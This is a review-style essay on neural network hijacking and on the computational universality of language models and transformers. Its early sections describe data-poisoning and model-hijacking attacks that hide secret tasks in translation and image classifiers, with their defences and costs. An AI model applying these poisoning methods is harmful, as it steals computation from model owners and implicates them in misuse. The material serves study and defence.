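*Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) hides classification tasks in models that translate or summarise text. These models output sentences, so the hidden answer has to be in the wording, which is feasible because a sentence has many acceptable translations. The attacker assigns each label of the hidden task its own set of very common words, runs example texts through a public translator, and edits each translation to use more of the correct label's words while roughly preserving the meaning. A model trained on these pairs learns to choose its words the same way for new texts. To get an answer, the attacker submits an ordinary, undisguised sentence and counts each label's words in the reply. A translation model hijacked this way identified the sentiment of sentences from a standard test set with 84.6% accuracy, and the paper reports no loss in translation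 quality.

In *Vera Verto* (2024), Zhang, Salem and colleagues hid text tasks in image classifiers. Their disguise network uses BERT, a language model, to turn a text into a list of numbers, then blends those numbers into a photograph. A hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier sorted news articles into five topics with 94% accuracy, one percentage point less than a model trained directly on the articles. The attacker added only 5,000 pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

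Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attack relies on the host network having more capacity than its own job requires. They tested this on a simple fully connected network that scored only 53% on its own job. The attack worked there too, which counts against the explanation.

*Osmosis Distillation* (2026) aims to reduce the number of added examples further. It blends the hidden task into pictures like the owner's, then applies dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic examples with a similar effect on training.

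### More classes than the host has

He and colleagues removed the limit on the number of classes, but they assumed a much more powerful attacker, who carries out the entire training. Such an attacker could be a contractor or someone who uploads finished models to a public repository.

Their attacker trains one additional layer that converts the host's output scores into labels for the hidden task. The attacker leaves this layer out of the model the owner receives. The layer uses the whole pattern of scores instead of only the highest, so ten scores can distinguish more than ten classes. This requires a service that returns all the scores. The attacker also learns a noise pattern and adds it to every input of the hidden task.

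With these additions, a ten-class house-number classifier also learned to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. Its accuracy on the signs was about 79%, which is 85% of the accuracy of a network trained only on them. The additions made little difference when the hidden task had no more classes than the host, so an attacker who controls the training needs very little special technique to teach a network both tasks. An MNIST classifier also trained on house numbers reached 92.2% of a dedicated network's accuracy without the noise or the extra layer, and 94.7% with both.

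### Hijacking without access to training

The attacker in *SnatchML*, by Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), plants nothing at all. They collect at least one labelled example for each class of their own task, run the host on these examples and store the host's output scores. (An attacker who can see inside the network may store the numbers from an internal layer instead.) For a new input x, they run the host again and look for the stored example with the most similar numbers. If ζ(x) is the host's list of numbers for x, and δ measures the distance between two lists, the answer is the label of the example x_i for which

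δ(ζ(x_i), ζ(x))

is smallest. The number of classes in the host's own job doesn't limit the number of classes here.

In one experiment, a small network trained to recognise facial expressions identified the right person out of 85 more than 40% of the time, against about 1% for guessing. Ghorbel and colleagues first tried related tasks like these, reasoning that a network trained on expressions also learns features that distinguish one face from another. They then tried unrelated tasks, and the output scores of a network trained on ImageNet photographs were enough to identify MNIST digits with 85% accuracy. They explain the results on unrelated tasks by saying that the host network acts like a random projection, a transformation that scrambles its inputs but keeps similar ones close together.

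If that is right, the host's training may contribute very little. Ghorbel and colleagues also tried an untrained network with random weights on the faces from the first experiment. It identified 47% of the people from its output scores and 67% from its internal numbers. (They headed the table's columns "trained", but the caption and the text describe the network as randomly initialised.) The two experiments may differ in other details, but these figures give no sign that learning to recognise expressions helped the host identify people. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the comparison with labelled examples, and an attacker can run a random network on their own computer instead of hijacking someone else's.

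### Defences

Defences that suppress a planted task tend to damage the host model's performance on its original task. Salem et al. put a denoising network, trained on clean photographs, in front of their hijacked CIFAR-10 classifiers. Accuracy on the hidden tasks fell to 11.1% for digits and 18.4% for faces, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell by 37 to 42 percentage points. He et al. tested four kinds of denoising against their attack on a traffic-sign classifier. Two mild filters barely reduced accuracy on the hidden task. Two stronger ones reduced it by about a quarter, but also cut accuracy on traffic signs from 90.8% to between 31% and 36%.

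Checking the data before training worked better. Zhang and colleagues discarded every example that lay too far from the average of its class, and accuracy on the hidden task fell almost to the level of guessing. The filtering also lowered the host's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. It requires examples that the owner knows to be clean, which an owner who depends on other people's data may not have.

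SnatchML leaves no poisoned data to find, so Ghorbel and colleagues tried to defend against it by changing the network being hijacked. They shrank a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays to a tenth of its width, which barely affected its diagnoses. An attacker using its output scores to distinguish viral from bacterial infections was then right 54% of the time, down from 76% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, an attacker with access to the network's internal values still scored 76%. The researchers also trained networks to perform badly at a forbidden task. In one network meant to recognize facial expressions, this reduced accuracy on expressions from 94% to 67%, while SnatchML's accuracy at the forbidden task, identifying people, rose from 29% to 33%.

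### What the attacker gains

Parasitic computing at the owner's expense is one of two harms that Salem and colleagues name and the later papers repeat. In 2021, hosting a model with Google in Europe cost between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour, which is roughly what the attacker would save.

An attacker could also skip the attack and train a small model of their own. They would need labelled examples of the task, but hijacking requires those too. They wouldn't have to build a disguise network, run it for every query, or get thousands of pictures into someone else's dataset. They would often get better answers. A ResNet18 trained openly on the CelebA task scores 80.4%, against 73.7% for the hidden version, and one trained on CIFAR-10 scores 89.7%, against less than 59%.

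*Vera Verto* is an extreme case. The attacker first trains BERT to classify the texts, then discards its last layer and builds the rest into the disguise. Without this training, the attack is far less accurate. The attacker therefore already has a nearly complete text classifier, and runs most of it for every query to get the answer from an image classifier smaller than BERT. As with the web servers in the Notre Dame experiment, handing over the work takes more computation than doing it.

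The attack on translation models makes more economic sense, because the attacker only has to count words and the service does the rest. Even so, a sentiment classifier can be much smaller than a translation model and cheap to run. Hijacking would save significant money if the hidden task needed a host model that the attacker could neither train nor rent, but recognising digits, news topics or sentiment doesn't need one.

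The other harm concerns accountability, because the owner gets the blame for what the model does. Salem and colleagues imagine an attacker who turns a harmless classifier into one that recognises faces in pornographic films or guesses people's sexuality, so that the owner appears to offer this service. Attackers can't achieve this with their own model, because the aim is to implicate someone else. Accuracy also matters less for this harm. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single successful use may be enough to hold the owner responsible.

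This argument is stronger than the one about computing costs, but it rests on imagined scenarios, and the accusation would be hard to prove. Without the disguise, Salem and colleagues' hijacked classifiers do no better, or barely better, than guessing at the hidden task, and they output only labels like "cat" until someone applies the label mapping. An accuser would have to produce both the disguise network and the mapping, and explain where they came from. SnatchML needs no disguise, but if an untrained network can identify faces by the same method, the owner's model being able to do so is weak evidence against the owner.

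Ghorbel and colleagues also consider misuse by a model's owner. A company might install an emotion-recognition model from a reputable vendor on its security cameras and secretly use it to track members of a minority. The company pays for its own computing, so this isn't parasitic. It is easier to conceal than installing a face-recognition model, because an inspector would find the vendor's model unaltered and receiving ordinary camera images. Ghorbel and colleagues see this as a problem for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which they read as judging a system's risk by the task it was trained for. To detect the misuse, an inspector would have to look outside the model for the stored examples of the people being tracked.

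## Why a prompted language model can run any program

Reprogrammed and hijacked classifiers can only sort inputs into categories. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an attacker might be able to make a recurrent network do much more. The attacker would have to find inputs that trigger three simple operations: adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1 from it, and moving the network's attention to another part of the input if the counter is zero. An attacker who could combine these operations freely could build any program from them, and so could steal computing for almost any task.

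Counters are enough because numbers can store a whole tape. The binary digits to the left of a Turing machine's head form one number and the remaining digits form another, each written with the digit nearest the head last. To move the head, the machine takes the last digit off one number and puts it on the end of the other. Adding a digit to the end of a number doubles the number and adds that digit, so putting a 1 on the end of 101 (5) gives 1011 (11). The machine can double a counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to a spare counter. When the original counter reaches zero, the conditional operation moves on to the next part of the program. This is too slow to be practical, since a tape of 100 cells needs numbers of up to about 2^100, but a machine can be universal however long it takes.

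Elsayed and colleagues did not try this. Language models later made a similar plan workable because a user can describe an elementary operation in text instead of searching for a pattern that triggers it.

### A model with an external memory

A language model that always gives the same answer to the same text is equivalent to a finite automaton, because its context window is limited. To get around this limit, Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external read-write memory. This memory was a dictionary, which stores values under names and can grow without limit.

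The test program was U(15,2), a universal Turing machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, named A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1, which makes it one of the smallest universal machines known. Its complete table has 30 entries. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, staying in A if the symbol was 1 and switching to B if it was 0. It halts when it reads a 1 in state J. The program it runs is encoded on its tape.

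Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. Suppose the machine is in state A and its head is on cell 42, which contains a 1.

1. The software fetches the prompt for state A. It looks up the head's position, then the content of cell 42, and pastes the 1 into the prompt.
2. The model receives some worked examples, followed by a default result and an alternative that applies if the pasted symbol equals 1. It writes out the alternative, which says to write 1, move right and stay in state A.
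3. The software picks these instructions out of the answer. It stores a 1 in cell 42, raises the head's position to 43 and selects the prompt for state A again.

State F does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Flan-U-PaLM answered all 29 correctly. The model never receives any other prompt, so this proves that runs of any length will be correct.

The software around the model stores the tape, finds the right cell, inserts its content into the prompt, counts the head's position and carries out the instructions. The model only decides whether a condition like "0 equals 1" holds, then copies one of two results already in the prompt. Schuurmans restricted the software to simple pattern matching that a finite automaton can do, so that it would not be universal by itself. But a finite automaton with an unlimited read-write memory is essentially a Turing machine.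 A table of 29 lines could replace Flan-U-PaLM, and the system would still work.

Even this small contribution was difficult to get. Some of the models Schuurmans tried failed, and small changes in wording mattered. Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably handle conditions with an "else" branch, so every prompt had to use a default and a single exception.

### Decoding as a Lag system

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) accepted that the outside parser weakened this result. They removed the parser and the dictionary, and used the text itself as memory.

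Their proof uses Lag systems, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a finite list of rules of the form

x_1 x_2 … x_N → y.

At each step, the system finds the rule whose left side matches the first N symbols of the string. It appends that rule's right side, which may be one or more symbols, to the end of the string, then deletes the first symbol. It stops when it produces a halt symbol or when no rule matches.

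As a small example, take N = 1, the rules 0 → 1, 1 → 0 and # → halt, and the string 011#.

- The first symbol is 0, so the system appends a 1 and deletes the 0. The string is now 11#1.
- The first symbol is 1, so the system appends a 0 and deletes the 1, which gives 1#10.
- The same rule applies again and gives #100.
- The first symbol is #, so the system halts. After the marker it leaves 100, which is 011 with every digit inverted.

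Autoregressive decoding also reads text and appends to it. Instead of deleting a symbol, the software around a language model can move the start of the context window forward by one symbol. In the example, the complete text would grow to 011#100, and the window would stop on the #.

Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a Lag system can imitate any deterministic language model decoded in this way. The system has one rule for each possible string in the window, with the model's output for that string on the right side. The proof shows that the model can compute no more than a Lag system can. To show that a real model can compute everything a Lag system can, they needed a universal Lag system with few enough rules to check one by one.

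### Turning a queue into a tape

The simplest useful rule is x → x for every symbol x. It turns abcd into bcda, then cdab, dabc and abcd again. The string acts as a rotating queue. Every symbol reaches the front in turn, so a Lag system can access all of its memory even though it reads only the beginning.

A Turing machine's head also has to move in both directions. Schuurmans and colleagues mark the symbol under the head and use rules that apply to two symbols at a time. The system appends the first symbol unchanged if neither is marked, with the mark added if the second is marked, and without the mark if the first is marked. In this example, a capital letter shows the mark, which starts on c.

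| Step | Window | Appended | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | a b C d |
| 1 | a b | a | b C d a |
| 2 | b C | B | C d a B |
| 3 | C d | c | d a B c |

The mark has moved one place left, from c to b. In general, this takes n − 1 steps for a string of n symbols.

Moving it to the right is much harder. When a symbol is at the front, the window also shows its right neighbour but not its left one, which has already gone to the back. So when d is at the front, the window doesn't show that the mark was on c. The mark instead goes around the circle the other way, moving left until it reaches d. To stop it there, the rules leave a stationary marker on c and send two others to the left, a fast one and a slow one that advances one place each time the fast one catches up with it. Schuurmans and colleagues compare the two moving markers to the second hand and minute hand of a clock.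 When the slow marker reaches d, it appears in the same window as the stationary marker on c. That triggers a final signal, which travels around the circle and fixes the head on d.

For a string of n symbols, one leftward step of the Turing machine takes 2n rule applications, and one rightward step takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 applications to go left and 980,400 to go right.

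The tape must also be able to grow. A symbol # marks its end, and when the head moves onto the #, a rule appends two symbols, a new blank cell and another #, instead of one. Only this kind of rule makes the string longer. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a system whose rules always append exactly one symbol is not universal, whatever the size of its window. It is at most a linear bounded automaton, a machine that can use only the space its input takes up.

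### Testing 2,027 rules on Gemini

Applying this construction to U(15,2) gives a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each symbol combines a tape symbol with an optional machine state and an optional position marker. Only 16 of the rules append two symbols. The researchers represented each symbol as a pair of tokens so that a language model could handle it easily.

The test used gemini-1.5-pro-001, a publicly available Google model. Each request contained the same system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), which listed all the rules, followed by the next two symbols of the string. The model replied with one or two symbols and a stop token. The software discarded the stop token, appended the symbols to the string and moved the window forward by one symbol.

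After some experimentation, the team found a single system prompt under which Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly. As in the 2023 proof, checking a finite number of cases covers runs of any length, because each request contains only the fixed system prompt and one pair of symbols. The system prompt describes the machine and the string contains the user's program, so running a different program requires changing only the string.

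Google controls access to Gemini's weights, so outsiders can repeat the test only while the company offers that version. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) ran a similar test on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, which anyone can download. They also shortened the universal Lag system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, with 14 rules that append two symbols. An automated process searched for the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules Llama got wrong to improve the next attempt. With the final prompt, Llama applied every rule correctly.

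### One transformer for every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved universality in a different way. They did not test an existing model, but designed a transformer Γ with this property: for every computable function φ there is a prompt π_φ such that, for every input x,

readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x).

Here *tokenize* writes x in the transformer's alphabet, the dot joins two pieces of text, *generate* is ordinary autoregressive decoding, and *readout* extracts the answer from the generated text. The order of the choices is important because the same transformer must work for all functions, and each function's prompt must work for all its inputs.

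The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, and jump if it is 1. A jump can cover any distance, but the alphabet has only 23 tokens, so Qiu and colleagues write the distance as a row of signs, such as three plus signs for a jump three instructions ahead.

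The transformer executes the program by writing a log of the instructions it has carried out. The text never states what is on the tapes, but the transformer can work this out from the log. Adding up the recorded moves to the left and right gives a head's current position, and attention can find an earlier point in the log with the same total, when the head was on the same cell. The input x is also written as a log, listing the moves and writes that would have put it on tape A.

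Some trivial explanations might seem to account for the theorem, and Qiu and colleagues rule them out:

- The transformer can't have memorised all computable functions, because there are infinitely many and its size is finite.
- The prompt can't list all the answers, because it is finite too and the function may have infinitely many inputs.
- The *tokenize* and *readout* steps can't secretly do the computing, because they take time proportional to the length of the input and the answer, and many functions take longer than that.

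The log is essential because a transformer that has to answer immediately can't even determine whether an input of arbitrary length has an odd number of 1s. The log needs a number of tokens proportional to t for a t-step computation on a two-tape Turing machine, and at most about t log t tokens on a machine with more tapes. This is far fewer than rotating a queue would require.

The theorem shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that any company's model is one. Other researchers have also designed weights that make a network behave like a computer. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and a context window that can hold the entire log, however long it gets. Qiu and colleagues show that rounded numbers suffice if their precision grows with the logarithm of the computation's length, but number formats used in practice have fixed precision.

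Schuurmans and colleagues used a real model but needed an unusual decoding loop, while Qiu and colleagues kept the ordinary loop but had to design a model for the purpose. Neither showed that a real model can run any program with the ordinary loop.

### Untrained models

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with what they called an extreme conjecture, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer before any training. On this view, training on human text only makes the computer understandable to people.

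Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on small language models with random weights. Such models can't follow written instructions, so instead of using a system prompt, they trained two additional networks that together form a codebook. The encoder translates each symbol of the Lag system into input for the model, and the decoder translates the model's output back. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. This closely resembles adversarial reprogramming, with a frozen network between an input map and an output map.

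The search found a codebook under which the random models applied all 1,857 rules correctly, as long as they were above a minimum size, which depended on their design. It worked for both transformers and recurrent networks. The codebook translates symbols one at a time, so when a rule depends on two symbols, the random network has to combine them. But the codebook was trained using the correct result of every rule, so the information about the rules came from that training, not from the network.

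This fits with the results of Englert and Lazić, who reprogrammed random image classifiers to recognise digits. It also supports the conjecture for the kinds of network that Lewandowski and colleagues tried, although finding universal networks among some random ones doesn't prove that nearly all random networks are universal.

They conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. An outsider can program a trained model in English, but would have to train a codebook before programming an untrained one.

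### The loop around the model

One objection to the proofs for Gemini and Llama is that commercial services don't decode text this way. Normally the model's answer directly follows the text it has read, but in the Lag system it goes at the end of a string that may extend far beyond the window. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this might seem peculiar, because the model was trained to predict the token straight after the window.

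Lewandowski and colleagues reply that their loop naturally generalises ordinary decoding and is identical to it whenever the whole string fits into the window. Appending two symbols at once requires only a stop token, which ordinary decoding already has. They add that developers commonly combine a fixed system prompt with a sliding window.

The first reply doesn't apply to the actual demonstration, where the window held two symbols and the string always had at least three, so the two kinds of decoding never coincided. The objection still isn't decisive, because a customer can run the loop on their own computer with a few lines of code, sending one ordinary request for each rule application. This code does much less than the 2023 parser, since it doesn't have to look up memory addresses or count a head position.

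The proofs show that a model together with this loop is universal. The 2024 paper's claim that this happens "without external intervention" overstates the model's role, since the loop stores the string, keeps track of the window and sends the system prompt again at every step. The loop provides the unlimited memory, and the model alone is still a finite automaton, as Schuurmans observed earlier.

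An attacker would gain little from this, because they would have to provide all the storage and send 2,027 rules with every request, just to have the model look up one of them.

### Deterministic decoding

The proofs also need the model to give the same answer every time. Language models usually choose at random among the probable tokens, and one wrong symbol can ruin the rest of a computation.

Schuurmans and colleagues avoid this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the choice, to zero, so that the model always produces the most probable token. They also fix any random seeds that affect the output. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, point out that even ordinary sampling uses a deterministic generator to make its seemingly random choices, so the prompt and the generator's seed together determine the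 output.

This answers the objection in theory. In practice, a customer of a hosted model can use only the settings the operator makes available. The test results also apply only to the exact model tested. Schuurmans and colleagues expect almost all current language models to pass, but think each would probably need its own system prompt.

Even if the model made only one random mistake in a million rule applications, a single rightward step on a string of 100 symbols would go wrong more than 60% of the time.

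### Finite memory

Neither a language model nor a laptop is strictly universal, because both have finite memory. Lewandowski and colleagues call an ordinary computer universal because it can perform any computable task "within its available resources", and they apply the same standard to language models.

The comparison is fair, but the limit falls in a different place in each kind of proof. In the Lag system, the string is stored on the user's disk, and the context window only has to hold the system prompt and two symbols. The user can add storage whenever the string gets too long, just as with a laptop, and would run out of time or money long before running out of disk space.

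In the construction by Qiu and colleagues, the entire log has to stay in the context window. Each step takes at least one token and the prompt takes up space too, so a window of 200,000 tokens allows fewer than 200,000 steps. An ordinary processor performs that many in a fraction of a millisecond. The user can't add memory by enlarging the window, because its size is part of the model.

### Trivial systems are universal too

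Universality is a low bar that even card games and presentation software meet. In their 2024 paper, Schuurmans and colleagues prove that their decoding loop also makes a 4-gram model universal. A 4-gram model is one of the oldest and simplest kinds of language model, a table that determines each symbol from at most the three before it. The proof is immediate because each rule of the universal Lag system reads two symbols and appends one or two, so the rules already form such a table. In the demonstration, Gemini's role was to reproduce this table.

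Schuurmans and colleagues say that a language model has the same ultimate power as a conventional computer but a far better interface, since people can tell it what they want without writing a program. They don't claim that universality makes Gemini special. Lewandowski and colleagues go further and use universality to answer critics who say that language models can't plan or reason logically, citing tests in which the models fail at simple tasks. They argue that a universal system has a prompt for every computable behaviour, so these failures must come from the prompt rather than from inherent computational limits.

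This is true in a sense, but the same argument implies that a 4-gram table has no inherent limits either, and that it fails to solve a logic puzzle only because someone gave it the wrong input. The prompt that the theorem guarantees may be a complete program in an obscure encoding, and running it may take longer than anyone can wait. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of a computation limits what people can get from a model in practice, and the critics' tests concern this limit.

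An outsider who only needs a universal computer can run a table of 2,027 lines on their own laptop, which is faster than hijacking someone else's model and costs nothing. A hosted model is worth hijacking for tasks such a table can't readily do, like understanding a sentence or recognising what is in a picture. None of the simulations of U(15,2) used those abilities.

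## Building a computer out of a network's weights

In the proofs about prompted models, the prompt described a machine and the model looked up the machine's rules. Someone who can choose the weights doesn't need the description, because the weights can carry out the instructions. Several research groups have calculated such weights, either by hand or with a compiler, a program that translates programs from one form into another.

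### From a written program to weights

RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, is limited to operations that a transformer layer can perform. Its *select* command marks, for each position in a text, the positions that meet some condition. Its *aggregate* command averages a value over the marked positions. Together, these two commands correspond to attention. All other commands act on each position separately, as the small network in each layer does.

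For example, a RASP program can count how often each letter of "banana" occurs. It puts a start marker with the value 1 in front of the word and gives every letter the value 0. For each letter, it then selects the marker and all copies of that letter, and averages their values. For an "a", the average of one 1 and three 0s is 1/4, so a later step can work out that there are three copies. For the "b", the average is 1/2, so there is one copy.

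Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. It is mainly meant to give researchers networks whose workings they know exactly, so they can test methods for analysing trained networks. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar language and compiler that also support loops.

A network compiled from a RASP program runs only that program, and a longer program usually needs a larger network. For a network to work as a general computer, its weights must contain something like a processor, and the program must come from the input.

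### A transformer in a loop

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, designed a transformer that works this way. Its input is a table of numbers X, in which each column corresponds to one position in a text. Some columns hold the program, one instruction each. Others serve as memory, and the rest are a scratchpad for intermediate results. Ordinary software passes the table through the layers and uses the output as the next input:

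X ← TF(W; X).

Each pass rewrites the table in place, so the memory can change without the input getting longer. This differs from autoregressive decoding, and the network never produces a token.

Each pass executes one instruction. The machine has only one kind of instruction, called SUBLEQ, for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) means:

mem[b] ← mem[b] − mem[a]; if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c, otherwise go to the next one.

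This is enough for a universal computer, given unlimited memory. Addition, for instance, takes two subtractions. Subtracting x from a cell that holds 0 gives −x, and subtracting −x from y gives y + x.

### One instruction, step by step

Here is a small example with eleven columns. The program repeatedly subtracts 3 from 5 until the result is no longer positive.

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Scratchpad, including the program counter, which starts at 8 |
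| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 8 | SUBLEQ(6, 7, 10) |
| 9 | SUBLEQ(4, 4, 8) |
| 10 | SUBLEQ(4, 5, 10) |

The program counter is the address of the instruction to execute next. The table stores addresses and numbers in binary, with +1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 0. Each memory and program column also has a label with its own address.

1. **Fetch.** The counter contains 8, which is 1000 in binary, or (+1, −1, −1, −1). Attention multiplies it digit by digit with each column's label and adds up the products. Column 8 scores 4, because all four digits match. Column 9, with the label 1001, scores 2, and column 7, with the label 0111, scores −4. The design magnifies these differences so much that almost all the attention goes to column 8, and its three addresses, 6, 7 and 10, arrive in the scratchpad. (The counter also matches itself, so attention actually returns the average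 of the scratchpad's old and new content. The small network in the same layer doubles this average and subtracts the old content.)
2. **Read.** Two attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention step working side by side, use the addresses 6 and 7 in the same way. They bring the numbers 3 and 5 into the scratchpad.
3. **Subtract.** To subtract 3, the network adds −3. In the usual binary notation for negative numbers, it gets −3 by flipping every digit of 0011 and adding 1, which gives 1101. Adding this to 0101, which is 5, and dropping the final carry gives 0010, or 2.
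4. **Write.** Attention now works in the opposite direction. Column 7 matches the address in the scratchpad, and the 2 replaces its old content.
5. **Branch.** The network sets a flag to 1 if the result is negative or zero. Here the result is 2, so the flag is 0 and the counter moves on to 9.
6. **Clean up.** Attention always mixes in a tiny amount from other columns. The last layer rounds the stored digits, so these errors can't build up over many passes.

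The network chooses the next address in step 5 without any "if". For each binary digit, it calculates

2·ReLU(p − flag) + 2·ReLU(q − (1 − flag)) − 1,

where p is the digit of the following address and q the digit of the jump address. With a flag of 0, the second term is always zero, because q is never more than 1, and the rest of the formula gives back p. With a flag of 1, the first term disappears and the result is q.

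The next passes go as follows.

| Pass | Column executed | Calculation | Next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | −1 − 0 = −1 | 10 |

The instruction in column 9 always jumps, because subtracting zero from itself gives zero. The instruction in column 10 changes nothing and jumps to itself, so further passes leave the table as it is. Giannou and colleagues mark the end of a program this way.

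### What the loop saves

The SUBLEQ machine needs nine layers and two attention heads, however long the program is. A longer program only needs more columns and more passes. Without the loop, the number of layers would have to grow with the number of instructions. Any particular set of weights still has a maximum memory, because doubling the number of columns adds a binary digit to every address, and the network has to be slightly wider to process it.

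Programs made only of subtractions are long, so Giannou and colleagues also describe a more flexible instruction, FLEQ. It replaces the subtraction with any function from a fixed list built into the transformer's weights, such as multiplying two matrices. A looped transformer with at most thirteen layers can then approximate the inverse of a matrix or train a small neural network whose weights are stored in the table.

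An outsider couldn't use a hosted chatbot this way. The machine needs tables of exact numbers as input and returns a whole table, while the chatbot's interface accepts text and returns tokens.

### Programming a recurrent network

Recurrent networks already contain a loop, because they update the same neurons repeatedly. In *A Neural Machine Code and Programming Framework for the Reservoir Computer*, Kim and Bassett (2023) programmed one kind of recurrent network, the reservoir computer. The connections between its neurons are random and stay fixed, so developers set only the output weights, which combine the neurons' activities into a result. Developers usually find these weights by running examples through the network, but Kim and Bassett calculated them from the network's equations, without any training data.

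The first step is to approximate each neuron's activity as a polynomial in the input. As a simplified example, suppose two neurons respond to an input x with x + x² and x − x². Output weights of 1/2 and −1/2 cancel the x terms, so the network computes x². A larger network has more terms to combine, and solving linear equations gives the weights for a given formula.

If the output also becomes the next input, the network follows an equation the programmer chooses. For logic circuits, Kim and Bassett used equations with two stable values, one for 0 and one for 1. A value that has drifted slightly moves back to the nearer stable value, which does the same job as the rounding layer in the SUBLEQ machine. They also programmed a playable version of the video game Pong.

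### A WebAssembly interpreter inside a transformer

In March 2026 the company Percepta presented a transformer that runs programs by writing tokens, as a language model does. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes it as having a WebAssembly interpreter in its weights. WebAssembly is a set of simple instructions that compilers can produce from languages such as C, and an interpreter is a program that reads and carries out such instructions.

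The network has seven layers and represents each token as a list of 36 numbers. That works out to about 63,500 weights in the layers, compared with 540 billion in the model Schuurmans used for his first proof.

A prompt to calculate 3 + 5 contains four instructions: put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add, and output the result. The stack is a pile of numbers, and instructions add and remove numbers at the top. The transformer then writes a log with the values 3, 5 and 8, each followed by the change in the stack's height (+1, +1 and −1). Finally, it writes the output 8 and a token for "halt". Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

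The log can only grow, so the network has to reconstruct the current state from it, much like the transformer that Qiu and colleagues designed. To find the stack's height, attention can give every entry equal weight and average the changes in height they record. If the changes are +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3, and multiplying by the number of entries gives a height of 1. A similar sum gives the position in the program.

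#### Looking up memory on a curve

Memory is more difficult, because the network has to find the value that the program last wrote to a particular address. In attention, every earlier entry has a key, a list of numbers that describes it, and the current step has a query. The score of an entry is the sum of the products of its key with the query. Percepta's attention heads use only two numbers for each key. An entry for address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a search for address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

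2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. In a search for address 5, the entry for address 5 scores 25, those for 4 and 6 score 24, and the one for 9 scores only 9.

(If a program has written to address 5 twice, both entries score 25. Tzamos says that ties produce an average, which would be wrong here, and his formula doesn't favour the later entry. A bonus that grows over time but always stays below 1 would solve the problem without letting a wrong address win.)

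Normally the network would compare the query with every key in the log. With two numbers per key, each key is a point in a plane and the query is a direction. The best match, the key with the highest score, is the point furthest in that direction. It must be on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around the points. Along this outline, the score rises to its maximum and then falls. The software can therefore check a point in the middle, see on which side the score is rising, and repeat the search on that half. A search among t points takes about log₂ t checks.

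For a log of a million entries, the faster search takes about 20 checks instead of a million comparisons. The search happens again for every token, so writing a million tokens takes about 20 million checks for each attention head, compared with about 500 billion comparisons in the normal way.

The method works efficiently only for keys with two or perhaps three numbers, and keys in ordinary language models have many more. It also assumes that a head uses only the best match, while ordinary attention mixes all the values according to their scores. Tzamos calls the model "completely standard", which is true of its layers but not of this way of decoding. He suggests approximating ordinary attention by retrieving the best k matches and mixing only their values.

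#### Reported speeds and demonstrations

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary CPU. He also promises millions of steps "in seconds", but at 30,000 tokens per second, a million instructions would take between half a minute and almost three minutes, depending on how many tokens each one needs.

The main demonstration is a Sudoku solver. Percepta compiled a conventional solver into WebAssembly and put it in the prompt. The transformer executed the solver and, in less than three minutes, solved a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala. At the reported speed, the run could have produced a log of up to about five million tokens, far more than the 200,000 that the largest widely used models accepted in early 2024. Tzamos also reports 100% accuracy on the Sudoku benchmarks he discusses. A correct solver running on a correct interpreter should achieve this, so the result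 is evidence about the interpreter and not about the network's ability to reason. daily.dev's *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, a summary of the post, mentions a second demonstration, in which the transformer ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the lowest-cost way to pair up two sets of items.

#### Trained or compiled

Secondary accounts differ on where the weights came from. Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use* says Percepta trained the transformer. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on the blog austegard.com, describes the central claim of Percepta's post as compilation, not training.

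Percepta calculated the weights rather than training them. The confusion comes from one sentence in the post, which says that the model "learns an interpreter", but the next sentence refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". The post also says that the transformer will execute any correct solver correctly, which test results for a trained network could not guarantee. Percepta describes its published software, transformer-vm, as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights.

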